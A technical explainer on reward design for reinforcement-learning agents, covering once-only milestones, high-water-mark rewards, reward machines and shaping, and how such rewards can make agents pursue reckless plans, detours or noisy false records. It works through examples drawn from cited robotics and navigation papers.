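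This is good evidence against rewarding an agent at every step for being near a target. It is weaker evidence against once-only rewards, which Vasan and colleagues did not test and which give an agent nothing for staying near the target. The task with the constant penalty also had a different ending condition, which required the arm to stop, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

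### When the agent can already succeed sometimes

The calculation with 20 choices in a row also shows when milestones become unnecessary. If the starting policy gets each choice right with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the agent succeeds about once in eight attempts instead of once in a million, which removes most of the wait for a first success.

Many training methods learn by comparing the attempts in a small batch. If the agent succeeds 12% of the time, a batch of eight attempts contains at least one success in 64% of cases. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, fewer than one batch in a hundred contains a success, and the agent learns nothing from the rest. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found this pattern in models that solve puzzles by generating videos. A success-only reward was enough for mazes, which the starting model already solved fairly often. It gave little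 useful signal on two harder puzzles, where the starting success rate was close to zero.

Vasan and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb for their own learning algorithm and settings, that rewarding success alone is enough if the untrained agent reaches the goal about ten times in 20,000 steps. By that standard, the 20-cell corridor doesn't need milestones, since a random walker reaches the end about 50 times. The longest corridor that would meet the standard has about 45 cells. Four real robots that met the standard, or came close to it, learned to reach targets from camera images within a few hours. The time limit on episodes can affect the count. One robot arm reached its target only 8 times with 30-second episodes but about 13 times with episodes of 3 or 6 seconds, presumably because more frequent restarts moved it out of unhelpful positions.

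If an untrained agent falls short, a curriculum that starts with easier versions of the task can raise the count without adding a reward. Vasan and colleagues suggest accepting a rough approach to the target at first and tightening the requirement later. A designer can also start the agent close to the goal. In the corridor, a random walker that starts from cell 19 succeeds on its first step half of the time, and the designer can then move the start back one cell at a time during training. This still takes some knowledge of the route, but the final reward doesn't encode it.

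Demonstrations do the same job for many current robots. *BEE* (2026) first trains a policy to copy human examples of each task, then improves on it with reinforcement learning. For plugging in a phone charger, hanging up a snack and placing a bowl, the only reward is 1 on completion. For aligning a cloth, it rewards changes in how well the cloth matches its target. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) starts from policies that succeed in 36%, 44% and 12% of attempts at three two-armed tasks. Training on only success or failure raised these rates to 92%, 88% and 38%. The method still takes considerable work to turn each outcome into weights for individual steps, so the credit-assignment problem remains even when the designer supplies no milestones.

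A reward for progress can also be learned instead of designed by hand. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) trains a classifier to tell successful episodes from failed ones, and rewards the robot for visiting states typical of success. Robots improved significantly faster than with the success-only reward, and the paper proves that the added reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But the classifier needs some successes to learn from, so it can't replace milestones for an agent that has never succeeded.

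A success-only reward may not be enough even when training starts from a capable policy. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) found that training a pretrained robot policy with a success-only reward did not converge reliably, and that a graded reward worked better. The paper's explanation is that a success-only reward treats a barely successful attempt and an efficient one alike. Once-only milestones wouldn't fix that by themselves, because two attempts that pass the same milestones and finish the task receive the same total reward before discounting, even if one was clumsier.

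## Why do these rewards depend on history, and how is that repaired?

A high-water-mark reward or a once-only bonus depends on what the agent achieved earlier, whereas a success-only reward or a signed delta can be calculated from the current step alone. The training program keeps a record of those earlier achievements, but the agent doesn't necessarily observe it, and most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the agent observes everything the reward depends on.

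That assumption is the Markov property. An environment has this property if the current state and action determine the probabilities of all possible next states and rewards, so that knowing the earlier steps would not improve the prediction. In a corridor with cells 0 to 6 and the goal in cell 6, a high-water-mark reward gives the agent 1 for stepping from cell 2 to cell 3 if the record is 2. If the agent has already reached cell 5 and returned to cell 2, the record is 5 and the reward for the same step is 0. The reward therefore depends on history, but the agent's movements still have the Markov property, because a step to the right from cell 2 always leads to cell 3.

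### A retreat that looks profitable

Many algorithms learn a value estimate for each state, which predicts the return from that state onwards. Suppose the agent sometimes slips back on its way to the goal. Without discounting, it has a reward of 4 left to collect when it first arrives in cell 2, but only 1 if it has slipped back there from cell 5. If the algorithm is given only the position and both cases are equally common, its estimate for cell 2 settles at 2.5, which is wrong in both cases.

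Such errors can also lead the agent to learn the wrong action. Suppose half of its visits to cell 4 are first arrivals, with a reward of 2 left to collect, and the other half follow a slip from cell 5, with 1 left. The estimate for cell 4 is then 1.5. In cell 5 the record is always 5, so the agent has exactly 1 left to collect, which is less than the estimate for cell 4.

Many algorithms score an action by adding its immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state. Finishing from cell 5 scores 1 + 0 = 1, while stepping back to cell 4 scores 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. The algorithm therefore ranks stepping back above finishing, even though stepping back earns no reward.

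The mistake shrinks as the agent repeats it, because each retreat adds another visit to cell 4 with a reward of only 1 left to collect. With a discount factor of 0.99, stepping back looks better than finishing until first arrivals fall to about 2% of the visits to cell 4.

So an agent that can't see the record may keep repeating the same loop of actions even though it never earns reward for doing so. That may have happened to the agent that kept picking up metal after its one-time reward. Retraining it with the flag among its observations would test this.

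### Adding the memory to the state

The standard repair is to add the missing information to the state. In the corridor, the state becomes a pair, the cell and the record. Cell 2 with a record of 2 and cell 2 with a record of 5 are then different states, with values of 4 and 1, so the algorithm can learn both values correctly. For once-only bonuses, the designer adds one on-off flag per milestone.

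*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, a 2019 paper on history-dependent rewards, states that this kind of repair is possible "except for pathological cases". Its example is a robot that should make coffee when somebody asks for it. If the state doesn't show whether a request is open, the robot may learn to always make coffee or never make it, depending on how common requests are and how much effort coffee takes. Adding a variable that records whether a request is open solves the problem.

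Once the state includes the record, a high-water-mark reward is an ordinary signed delta whose progress measure is the record. Nägele and colleagues point out that the usual guarantees then apply again, including the proof that Q-learning, a basic method for learning the values of actions, converges. They also note that storing every past reward would always work, but the memory would grow with each step. Tracking a maximum requires storing only one number.

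Sometimes the agent can already see whether it has received a reward. If a key disappears from the map for good when the agent picks it up, its absence gives the agent the same information as a flag. An inventory is less reliable. In Minecraft, an agent that has used up all its planks can't tell from its inventory that it has already received the bonus for making them.

### What the memory costs

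If k milestones always come in the same order, the program only has to store how many the agent has reached, which has k + 1 possible values. If they can come in any order, the program has to store a flag for each milestone, which gives up to 2ᵏ combinations. For 22 milestones, the first case has 23 possibilities and the second has up to 4,194,304. Crafter has 22 achievements, and the number of possible combinations is somewhere in between because many achievements require others first.

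Counters add more. The iron-pickaxe budget allows up to 163,840 combinations of counts, although the recipes rule out many of them.

Adding the record to the state creates far fewer states in a corridor. With cells 0 to 20, there are 21 positions and 231 possible pairs of position and record, since the record can't be lower than the position. But an algorithm that stores a separate estimate for each state now has to learn 231 estimates instead of 21, and what it learns about cell 2 with one record doesn't help it with cell 2 and another record.

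A neural network receives the record as one extra input, or the flags as 22 extra inputs, and can apply what it learns from one combination to similar ones, so it doesn't need a separate entry for each. It still needs enough varied experience to learn which flags matter where.

### Who gets to see the record?

PPO and many similar algorithms train two neural networks, or two parts of one network. The actor is the policy, which receives observations and chooses actions. The critic estimates the return, and the algorithm uses this estimate to assess whether an action was better or worse than expected. The robot needs only the actor after training, so a designer can give the critic information that the robot won't have later.

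Petrenko and colleagues give both the actor and the critic the history that the reward depends on. In their one-armed tasks, each receives 110 numbers, mostly positions, angles and speeds. Three of these numbers record that history: the "picked" flag and the two shortest distances so far.

Their network also has an internal memory that carries information from step to step, so in principle it could have computed these three numbers itself. A real robot can't measure everything available in a simulator, so they suggest giving the full list to the critic and only the available measurements to the actor.

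Wang and colleagues give their climbing robot's best progress so far only to the critic, because a critic without it might misjudge the value of a state. The actor sees the robot's current progress and the last five steps of joint and balance readings and actions. This history is too short to reveal a record set much earlier in the climb.

Giving the record to the critic is enough to correct the mistake in the corridor. The critic can now predict that an agent in cell 4 with a record of 5 has only 1 left to collect, so stepping back from cell 5 no longer looks like a gain. But the actor still can't distinguish an agent that has just reached cell 4 for the first time from one that has slipped back, so it has to respond to both in the same way.

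Leaving the record out of the actor's input is mostly harmless for a climbing robot, since the way forward is the same whether the robot is on new ground or has slipped back. The best speed may differ, though. If each step without a new record is penalised, a robot on new ground can rise 1 centimetre per step and avoid the penalty. A robot that has slipped back 10 centimetres would incur about 10 penalties at that pace before passing its record, but only about 2 at 5 centimetres per step. An actor without the record can't choose a different pace for each case.

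The problem is worse when the milestones lie in different directions. Suppose an agent can find a key in one room and a torch in another, and has picked up one of them and then lost it. Standing between the two rooms with empty hands, it can only guess which room still offers a bonus unless it has the flags or a memory of its own.

Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison with an actor that sees the record, but their robot's high success rate suggests that the actor could manage without it. Showing the actor the record could also cause problems on a real robot, because a running maximum of noisy measurements keeps the largest error. A single reading 10 centimetres too high would give the actor a false record for the rest of the attempt.

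### Rewarding the first visit, in 1996

The theory behind this repair predates most of the rewards it applies to. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) proposed describing history-dependent rewards in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Their algorithm then converts the task into an equivalent one whose reward depends only on an enlarged state.

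They pointed out that "reward the agent for reaching goal G" can mean several things, such as a reward at every step after the agent first reaches G, or at most once every k steps. The strictest version, a once-only milestone bonus, rewards only the first step at which G holds. Its formula requires that G is true now and was never true before.

The algorithm works backwards from the formula to find what the program must store. The agent earns the bonus now only if "G has never been true" held one step ago. That requires G to have been false at that step and the same condition to have held one step earlier. Going back further adds no new conditions, so the program needs to store only whether this one holds, which takes one bit.

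Other rewards need more memory. Suppose a reward requires Q to be true now and P to have been true two steps ago. There are four combinations of P and Q, and Bacchus and colleagues show that the enlarged task needs 12 states to keep track of the relevant past. If P must have been true exactly n steps ago, the program has to store P's value at each of the last n steps, which gives 2ⁿ possible histories. No encoding can merge these histories, because each one leads to a different sequence of future rewards.

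Bacchus and colleagues prove that a policy for the enlarged task has the same value as the corresponding history-dependent policy for the original one. A planner can therefore solve the enlarged task by standard methods. However, their algorithm needs to know in advance which states can follow which, and a reinforcement-learning agent usually starts without that knowledge.

### A machine with two milestones

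*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a form of memory that a program can update while the agent learns. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states. At each step, the program checks which important events have just happened, such as the agent picking up a key. These events and the machine's current state determine the reward and the next state.

For the key and the torch, with a once-only bonus of 1 for each, the machine needs four states:

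| Machine state | If the agent picks up the key | If the agent picks up the torch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither found yet | Pay 1, go to "key found" | Pay 1, go to "torch found" |
| Key found | Pay 0, stay | Pay 1, go to "both found" |
| Torch found | Pay 1, go to "both found" | Pay 0, stay |
| Both found | Pay 0, stay | Pay 0, stay |

The machine starts in the first state. Dropping an item doesn't change the machine's state, so picking the item up again earns no reward. If the agent could only find the torch after the key, the "torch found" state would be unnecessary, leaving three states.

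The reward has the Markov property once the agent sees both the environment's state and the machine's state, so any standard algorithm can then learn from the pair. But if the algorithm treats the four machine states separately, it may have to learn the way to the torch twice, once before finding the key and once after.

Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce the amount of experience the agent needs by reusing each step. After each step, the program computes the reward the step would have earned in each of the machine's states, and which machine state would have come next. The agent then learns from four experiences instead of one. For example, if it walks back to the torch after collecting that bonus, the real step earns no reward, but the copy for "key found" earns a reward of 1 and helps the agent learn the route for later episodes.

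The copies are accurate because the machine's state affects only the reward and not how the agent moves. The same method would work for a high-water-mark reward, since a program can easily calculate the reward a step would have given with a different record. The method requires an algorithm that can learn from steps its current policy didn't take. Q-learning can do this, and Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that it still converges to an optimal policy. PPO, which Petrenko and colleagues used, isn't designed to learn from such steps.

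A finite machine can reward the first three iron ingots by using one state for each count, but it can't keep an exact count with no upper limit. It also can't store an exact record on a continuous scale, such as a distance in metres, because there are infinitely many possible values. The designer has to divide the distance into a finite number of milestones or store the record as a separate number. Later work adds other kinds of memory, such as the stack in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

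### Paying only for steps with no way back

*Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) also tracks a task with a finite-state machine, but uses the machine's structure to decide which steps to reward. In its example, an agent must collect a blue flag and an orange flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. The machine has five states: no flags yet, blue only, orange only, both, and failed.

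Each state has a distance to completion, which is 2 at the start, 1 after the first flag and 0 after both. When the machine moves from state q to state q′, the agent receives

max(0, d(q) − d(q′)),

where d is the distance, but only if no sequence of events leads from q′ back to q. Otherwise it receives nothing.

This would be a clipped delta without that condition, which stops the agent from repeating a rewarded transition, so it can collect each reward only once. The program needs no record beyond the machine's state, but the reward is Markov only if the agent observes that state.

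The condition also means that the agent gets no reward for progress it could undo. If the machine tracks whether a door is currently open, the agent gets no reward for opening it, because it could close the door again. To reward this step, a designer can have the machine track whether the agent has ever opened the door. Once the agent has opened it, that stays true, so rewarding the change amounts to a once-only bonus.

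Giving each reward only once doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes. In the flag example, one plan collects the blue flag in 10 steps but runs out of time before reaching the orange one. Another collects the orange flag after 16 steps and the blue one 4 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the unfinished plan is worth 0.39 and the finished one 0.34. With a factor of 0.99, the unfinished plan would be worth 0.91 and the finished one 1.69, so the problem in this example comes from heavy discounting.

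Kwon and colleagues respond by changing the rewards during training. If the agent's success rate is too low after a set number of episodes, the program raises the reward for the next stage that the agent's best policy hasn't reached. In the example, the reward for the second flag goes from 1 to 101, which raises the value of the finished plan to 13.85 and leaves the unfinished one at 0.39.

Kwon and colleagues tested this method on two grid worlds, a game with floating balls and a simulated running robot, with ten trials for each setting. It generally learned faster than methods based on reward machines, especially when part of the task was impossible. The main exception was an office task with unreliable movements. They suspect that the agent went to the nearest coffee machine, which made the rest of its route longer.

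These results provide little evidence about the one-way condition itself. One comparison method left it out, but that method also gave a fixed reward for every improvement and didn't adjust its rewards during training.

### Teaching the algorithm to maximise a peak

A designer can also leave the reward alone and change the learning rule. Normally, the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If only the best moment of an episode matters, the designer can replace this sum with a maximum, so that the value is the larger of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. This method needs no record of earlier rewards, and it works when the environment and the policy are both deterministic.

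*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives a short example of how randomness breaks the rule. An agent that has already received 6 chooses between a gamble that gives 12 or 0 and a safer option that gives 9 or 7, with equal probability in each case. Counting the earlier 6, the gamble gives a maximum of 12 or 6, which averages 9. The safer option gives an average maximum of 8, so the gamble is better.

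The simple rule gets this wrong because it averages the second reward before comparing it with the first. It values the gamble at max(6, 6) = 6 and the safer option at max(6, 8) = 8. This doesn't account for the agent keeping its 6 if the gamble fails.

Veviurko and colleagues repair the rule by adding the highest reward so far to the state. This is necessary because the best choice depends on that reward. An agent that reached the same decision with no reward so far should take the safer option, which averages 8, rather than the gamble, which averages 6.

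A high-water-mark reward handles the example without a new learning rule. The first step gives a reward of 6. The gamble then adds 6 or 0, for an average total of 9, and the safer option adds 3 or 1, for an average total of 8.

The new rule may still learn faster. An ordinary value estimate keeps changing as the estimates for later states change, but under the maximum rule it stops depending on later states wherever the next reward is already the best one available. In a small five-state test, Veviurko and colleagues made the algorithm skip most of its updates from steps into the goal, to imitate a task where success is rare. The maximum rule needed far less training than the ordinary rule to find the best policy.

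They also trained agents to steer a ball through a maze with rewards in some of its cells. The ordinary algorithms tended to settle in a rewarded cell when the rewards were far apart, while the maximum versions reached the goal at every spacing tested. When random actions replaced some of the agent's own, the version with the record still solved the maze, but the version without it was unreliable. The maximum version also learned two tasks in which a robot arm moves a puck to a target, while the ordinary algorithm failed completely at both.

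However, the ordinary agents in these tests received a reward at every step based on their own position or the puck's, so they could keep collecting reward by staying in a good position. A high-water-mark reward would also have removed that incentive, but Veviurko and colleagues did not test one, so the results don't show whether the new learning rule has any advantage over it.

In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to many other summaries of rewards, including the minimum, the average and the variance. Their method works for any summary that can be computed one reward at a time, starting from the end of the episode. They want to avoid enlarging the state, partly because that can change how hard the task is to optimise.

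For random environments, Tang and colleagues replace the single number for each state with a probability distribution over outcomes. In the gambling example, this keeps 12 and 0 separate until the algorithm has compared each with the 6, so it correctly values the whole plan at 9. But if an agent can reach the decision with different records, it still needs to know its own record to choose well. They leave a full study of the random case to future work.

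Their experiments also show that the choice of what to maximise matters. They trained one agent to land a simulated spacecraft by maximising its largest discounted single-step reward. It fired its engines aggressively, flew erratically and tended to land hard. The largest single-step reward was a poor measure of progress towards a safe landing, and storing it more accurately would not have changed that.

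## What unwanted behaviour do they reward?

If the agent's state includes the record, an undiscounted high-water-mark reward has the form of potential-based shaping, with the record as the potential. Such shaping is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged only if the potential is zero when the episode ends, but the record never falls. The agent keeps the credit for its best moment whatever happens afterwards, so reaching a high point becomes a goal that competes with finishing the task.

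### Credit left over at the end

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small example of how potential left over at the end of an episode can mislead an agent. The agent can end the episode in either of two states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. Shaping adds 10γ to the first choice and 1,000γ to the second, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

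Grześ sets the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, even if the agent has only run out of time, so the last shaping reward subtracts all the potential the agent has built up. The same state can keep its normal potential in episodes that continue past it. Setting only the last shaping reward to zero doesn't help, because the same gap in potential can occur one step earlier.

Potential-based guarantees of this kind also cover records, because *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the approach to potentials that depend on any set of variables, including earlier events in the episode. But an ordinary high-water-mark reward does not subtract the added reward at the end of the episode, as these methods do, and neither does an undiscounted signed delta.

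### A plan that always fails

Suppose full progress is worth 10, with a separate bonus for success. A reckless plan always reaches 90% and then loses everything. A careful plan succeeds half the time, and otherwise reaches 20% before losing it. A third plan goes to 90% and stays there until time runs out. Without discounting, their average rewards are:

| Reward | Reckless plan | Stopping at 90% | Careful plan, bonus of 5 | Careful plan, bonus of 10 |
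|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-water-mark reward plus bonus | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 11 |
| Signed delta plus bonus | 0 | 9 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Bonus for success alone | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

With a bonus of 5, the reckless plan scores higher than the careful one under the high-water-mark reward, 9 to 8.5, even though the reckless plan never succeeds. Raising the bonus to 10 puts the careful plan ahead, 11 to 9. Under the signed delta, the reckless plan earns nothing, but with a bonus of 5, stopping at 90% still earns more than trying to finish.

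Discounting can make the reckless plan worth more than the careful one again. Suppose the reckless plan takes 50 steps, the careful plan takes 150, and each plan's rewards all arrive at its last step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus of 10, the reckless plan is worth 5.4 and the careful plan is worth 2.4.

Whether this is a fault depends on the task. Peak progress is the right objective for the agent that divides a network into two groups, because its answer is the best division it ever found, but it is the wrong objective for an agent that has to hand over a finished result. *TRCA* (2026) rewards language-model agents the first time they satisfy each item on a checklist, and acknowledges that its reward has no penalty if an item later stops being satisfied. *ProCredit* (2026) instead uses a signed delta for such agents, so an agent that undoes a step loses the credit for it.

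### The bulb beside the crate

To avoid this problem, Bushuyeu and colleagues use signed deltas for carrying bulbs in their light-bulb benchmark, although they reward record height for climbing. Under a record-based reward, the robot could carry the old bulb almost to the disposal crate, drop it, and keep nearly all the credit for disposing of it. That credit can reach 10, and the penalties are much smaller.

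The argument is right about records, but a signed delta doesn't fully solve the problem in this example, because progress is measured by the distance between the bulb and the crate. If the bulb starts 3 metres away and the robot drops it 30 centimetres from the crate, the bulb has covered 90% of the distance and lands about that close. The robot keeps roughly 9 under either reward.

The difference is larger for the new bulb, which has to go up to a socket. Suppose the bulb starts 4 metres from a socket 2.4 metres above the floor, and the robot brings it within 20 centimetres before dropping it. With a record-based reward, the robot would keep 9.5. With the signed delta, it keeps only 5, because the bulb is 2 metres from the socket by the time it falls below a height of 40 centimetres and the episode ends.

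For the separate climbing task, Bushuyeu and colleagues rely on a penalty for falling. Their reward weights are 500 per metre of new height, 500 for success and −200 for a fall. If the smaller reward terms are ignored, a robot that gains more than 40 centimetres before falling therefore receives more reward than one that never leaves the floor.

Their robot's pelvis is 0.79 metres high when it stands and has to rise above 1.82 metres, a gain of about 1.03 metres. The robot earns about 264 if it reaches 90% of that gain and falls, about −97 if it falls at 20%, and about 1,015 if it succeeds and the bonus comes only once. A careful robot that either succeeds or falls at 20% would have to succeed about a third of the time to match a reckless one that always falls at 90%. That is fairly easy for a trained robot but hard for one that has just started to learn.

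These arguments are all based on the formulas. In Bushuyeu and colleagues' tests, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 robot model failed all twelve subtasks, as did a policy that did nothing and one that took random actions. Human operators controlling the robot completed eight.

The tests do show how generous scoring by a record can be. A failed attempt gets partial credit for the largest number of success conditions it met at any one moment, up to 0.5. On the subtask of putting the old bulb in the crate, random actions scored 0.33, while GR00T scored zero. Overall, GR00T scored 0.088, compared with 0.086 for doing nothing.

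### Paid for the longer walk

Once-only rewards can also favour a detour that loses no progress. In the 2018 city-navigation task of *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, each new panorama between 200 and 100 metres from the goal earns (200 − d)/100 of the goal reward, where d is its distance from the goal in metres. A roundabout route passes more of these panoramas, so it can earn more reward than a direct one.

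A detour could more than double the reward the agent collects while approaching the goal. Panoramas are about 10 metres apart on average. On a straight approach, the agent passes panoramas at 190, 180 and so on down to 110 metres, and collects 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.9 = 4.5 times the goal reward. On a slanting route that brings it only 5 metres closer per panorama, it passes 19 panoramas and collects 9.5 times the goal reward, without visiting a panorama twice or moving away from the goal.

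The paper calls the possible gain slight. It is much larger in this example, though real streets may offer few such routes. The training program also capped every reward at 1, so the true difference depended on the scale of the goal reward. The published scores count only rewards for reaching goals, so they don't show whether agents took such detours. The number of steps agents needed did grow in line with the distance to the goal, but a detour near the end would add about the same number of steps to every trip and could easily go unnoticed.

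This happens because the reward at each panorama depends on how close the agent is to the goal, not on how much closer it has come. With a high-water-mark reward on distance, the straight and slanting routes would earn the same total before discounting. An agent might also learn to follow the rising rewards instead of learning to read the description of its goal, which the paper gives as another reason to keep the rewarded area small.

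### Records made of noise

An agent can also set records without making any progress, if its measurements contain errors. Suppose a robot stands still and takes 1,000 readings of its progress, each with an independent error from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The chance that a single reading is more than 3.2 standard deviations too high is about 1 in 1,450. The chance that none of the 1,000 readings is that high is therefore

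(1 − 1/1,450)^1,000 ≈ 0.5.

So the largest error has an even chance of exceeding 3.2 standard deviations, and its average is also about 3.2. The first reading is correct on average, so the record rises by an average of about 3.2 standard deviations while the robot does nothing. If the standard deviation is 2 centimetres, the robot earns the reward for about 6.5 centimetres of movement.

This false reward grows slowly, from 2.5 standard deviations after 100 readings to 3.9 after 10,000. A clipped delta is far worse because it rewards every upward jump between readings, adding an average of 0.56 standard deviations per step, or about 564 over 1,000 steps. A signed delta gives zero false reward on average, because the errors in the intermediate readings cancel.

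More dangerously, the agent may be able to choose how noisy its readings are. If the error has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in a dark corner, standing there for 1,000 steps raises the record by about 32 centimetres. The agent may then learn to seek out the corner. After a false record, the agent also earns nothing for real progress until a reading exceeds that record.

In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to find and fetch objects in houses. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, estimated the robot's progress from 0 to 1 using its camera images. The reward was the rise in the highest estimate so far. They found that if the model mistook another object for the target, one false estimate could earn the robot most of the available reward, leaving little for real progress.

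Yong and colleagues give the example of the progress estimates 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2. The robot receives 0.8 for the mistaken third estimate, and can then earn at most 0.1 more even if it completes the task. To prevent this, they compare each estimate with the median of its neighbours, and set it to zero if it exceeds that median by more than 1 divided by the number of subgoals, or 0.25 for a task with four. Here the neighbours' median is 0.15, so the filter removes the 0.9, and the later rise to 0.2 earns 0.1. The filter needs later estimates as well as earlier ones, so it runs after the robot has collected its experience and before the policy changes.

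The median filter removes isolated spikes. Qwen, one of the other models tested, tended to report completion too early, mostly because it wrongly recognised a laptop. The filter does not remove such an error if it lasts for most of the nine-step window.

Yong and colleagues also limited the harm by using this reward only for the first 200,000 steps, to give the value estimates a good start. The policy then trained for 20 to 50 million steps on task success and a small reward for confident action choices. Adding only the early progress reward to the success reward raised the success rate from 85.0% to 87.1% on finding objects and from 65.2% to 68.0% on fetching them. They report no run without the filter, so its contribution is unclear.

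### How large should the success bonus be?

The simplest remedy for the reckless plan is a larger success bonus. In the earlier example, where the careful plan succeeds 50% of the time, any bonus above 6 makes the careful plan better. The less often the careful plan succeeds, the larger the bonus has to be. It has to exceed 62 if the plan succeeds 10% of the time, and 692 if it succeeds 1% of the time.

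A bonus that is large enough for a trained agent may be much too small for one early in training, which may settle on the reckless plan before it has practised the careful one enough to get more reward from it. Making the bonus very large doesn't help if the training program caps rewards, as the city-navigation program did. Shrinking the progress rewards can give the same ratio of bonus to progress reward, but they then provide less guidance, which is their purpose.

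Malegaonkar and colleagues gave a tiny reward, ε, for stepping onto familiar tiles, and sized it so that an agent collecting it at every step forever would earn a discounted total below the success reward of 1. That total, ε/(1 − γ), was 0.156 on the invisible path and 0.118 in the task of remembering an object.

For an agent one step from the goal, finishing now gives 1, while collecting ε first and finishing a step later gives ε + γ. Finishing now is better if ε is less than 1 − γ, which is the rule's condition. An agent n steps from the goal should compare the total with γⁿ, the discounted value of success. Even at the time limits of the two tasks, success was worth 0.53 and 0.43, so both rewards also pass this stricter test.

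An agent can collect at most the whole progress budget from a high-water-mark or once-only reward, so the rule would require a success bonus above 10 in the reckless-plan example. That is enough if the agent can succeed reliably, but not if success is uncertain. With a bonus of 11 and a 10% chance of success, the careful plan earns 3.9 on average, while the reckless one earns 9.

The rule also doesn't cover what an agent will find while it learns. On the invisible path, the tiny reward nearly eliminated success even though it satisfied the rule by a wide margin. The damage was smaller in the memory task, where the two network designs that had beaten chance without the extra reward fell from 76% to 73% and from 86% to 74%.

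*ViStep-RL* (2026) trains visual agents with a progress measure that reserves part of the total for a verified final answer, so an agent can't collect full credit from intermediate results alone. The measure also uses signed changes, so losing a verified result and getting it back earns no net progress.

### Charging for losses

A designer can keep the record and subtract a penalty C whenever the agent loses its progress. With a success bonus of 5, the reckless plan then earns 9 − C and the careful plan earns 8.5 − C/2. The careful plan is better than the reckless one if C is above 1, and better than doing nothing if C is below 17.

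But if the careful plan succeeds only 10% of the time, no charge C makes it the best option. It then earns 3.3 − 0.9C, which beats the reckless plan only if C is above 57 and beats doing nothing only if C is below about 3.7. A charge high enough to deter the reckless plan therefore makes doing nothing the agent's best option.

Something similar happened when Malegaonkar and colleagues penalised agents for stepping off the invisible path. Without an exploration bonus, none of the training runs they checked reached the goal in 20 million steps, so the agents never received the success reward that would have justified the risk.

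Penalizing every backward step can discourage necessary detours if the agent doesn't get the penalty back when it regains the lost ground. In the corridor with the locked door, adding a penalty of 1 per lost cell to the high-water-mark reward gives the necessary detour a total of −2, compared with 1 under a signed delta. Penalizing only irreversible failures, such as a broken bulb or a fall, avoids this, but the designer has to know which failures can't be undone.

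### Taking everything back

Taking back the progress rewards before the episode ends removes the leftover credit completely. In the reckless-plan example, only the success bonus remains, so the reckless plan and stopping at 90% both earn nothing, while the careful plan earns half the bonus.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that letting agents keep their exploration bonuses until the last step of an episode, then subtracting them all at once, can fail badly in practice. They trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards and episodes that can be very long, using random network distillation bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states. They tried two versions of the method, with one run each, and neither scored a point.

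The problem is that discounting makes later penalties count for less, so a penalty must be larger to cancel an earlier bonus. Cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step takes a penalty of 1/γ^(N−1) on step N, which is about 23,000 at the end of a 1,000-step episode with a discount factor γ of 0.99. Taking each bonus back after a fixed delay worked best with a delay of one step, but even then agents scored lower than with the ordinary exploration bonus.

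Fading the bonus out during training did no better. Agents did well at first, but their scores fell sharply as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered. Forbes and colleagues had more success with a method that changes a bonus only when it would alter which action looks best for the game's own score. A version that introduces these changes gradually significantly outperformed the ordinary bonus over 20 runs. However, the method relies on value estimates, which are poor early in training.

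These results are for novelty bonuses, which can keep coming throughout an episode, not high-water-mark rewards. A record also allows a gentler way to take back the bonus. If m is the old record and m′ the new one, the program can give a reward of γm′ − m at each step, with a final potential of zero. An agent with a record of 10 and a discount factor of 0.99 then loses 0.1 for each step it waits and 10 at the end. The method that Forbes and colleagues tested makes no deductions along the way, so the deduction at the end grows with each step of delay.

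*Event2Reward* (2026) uses this form of shaping for robots. The potential is a learned estimate of current progress, set to zero in terminal states. The estimate is also meant to fall when the robot loses something it had achieved, since otherwise the reward would encourage the actions that caused the loss.

Even the gentler repayment makes the last step look unattractive. With a record of 10 and a success bonus of 5, an agent receives −5 when it succeeds. Finishing is still better than running out of time, when the agent receives −10 and no bonus, but the agent has to learn this from its value estimates. If those are wrong, the guarantee about the optimal policy helps little.

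### Making the agent hold its progress

A holding time reduces the effect of brief flukes. The program raises the record only to a level the agent has held for several steps, measured as the lowest of its last few readings. For the motionless robot with 1,000 noisy readings, a five-step hold would typically keep the record to about 0.7 standard deviations above the true value, instead of 3.2. However, each reward arrives four steps later. As with the median filter, the improvement is much smaller if errors last for many steps.

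Many of the success conditions in Bushuyeu and colleagues' benchmark include a holding time. For example, the robot has to keep the ladder in place for one second and hold the new bulb off the bench for half a second. Their separate climbing task instead requires the robot to be high enough, close enough to the ladder and moving at less than 1.5 metres per second. They intend the speed limit to exclude a robot that is only passing through.

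A leaping robot can stay within a speed limit, because it slows down near the top of its leap. If it moves straight up and down, its speed stays below 1.5 metres per second for about 0.3 seconds, or 15 control steps. A robot that lunged upwards from a high rung could meet all three conditions in mid-air. Requiring the robot to meet them for half a second would rule this out.

The right holding time depends on how long a false success can last. If the agent could stand steadily at 90% for a few seconds before it fell, requiring it to hold for that long would not stop the reckless plan. The agent would still keep its reward of 9, so the designer would also need a large enough success bonus, a penalty for the fall, or a rule that takes the reward back at the end.

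## How are once-only rewards used to train language-model agents?

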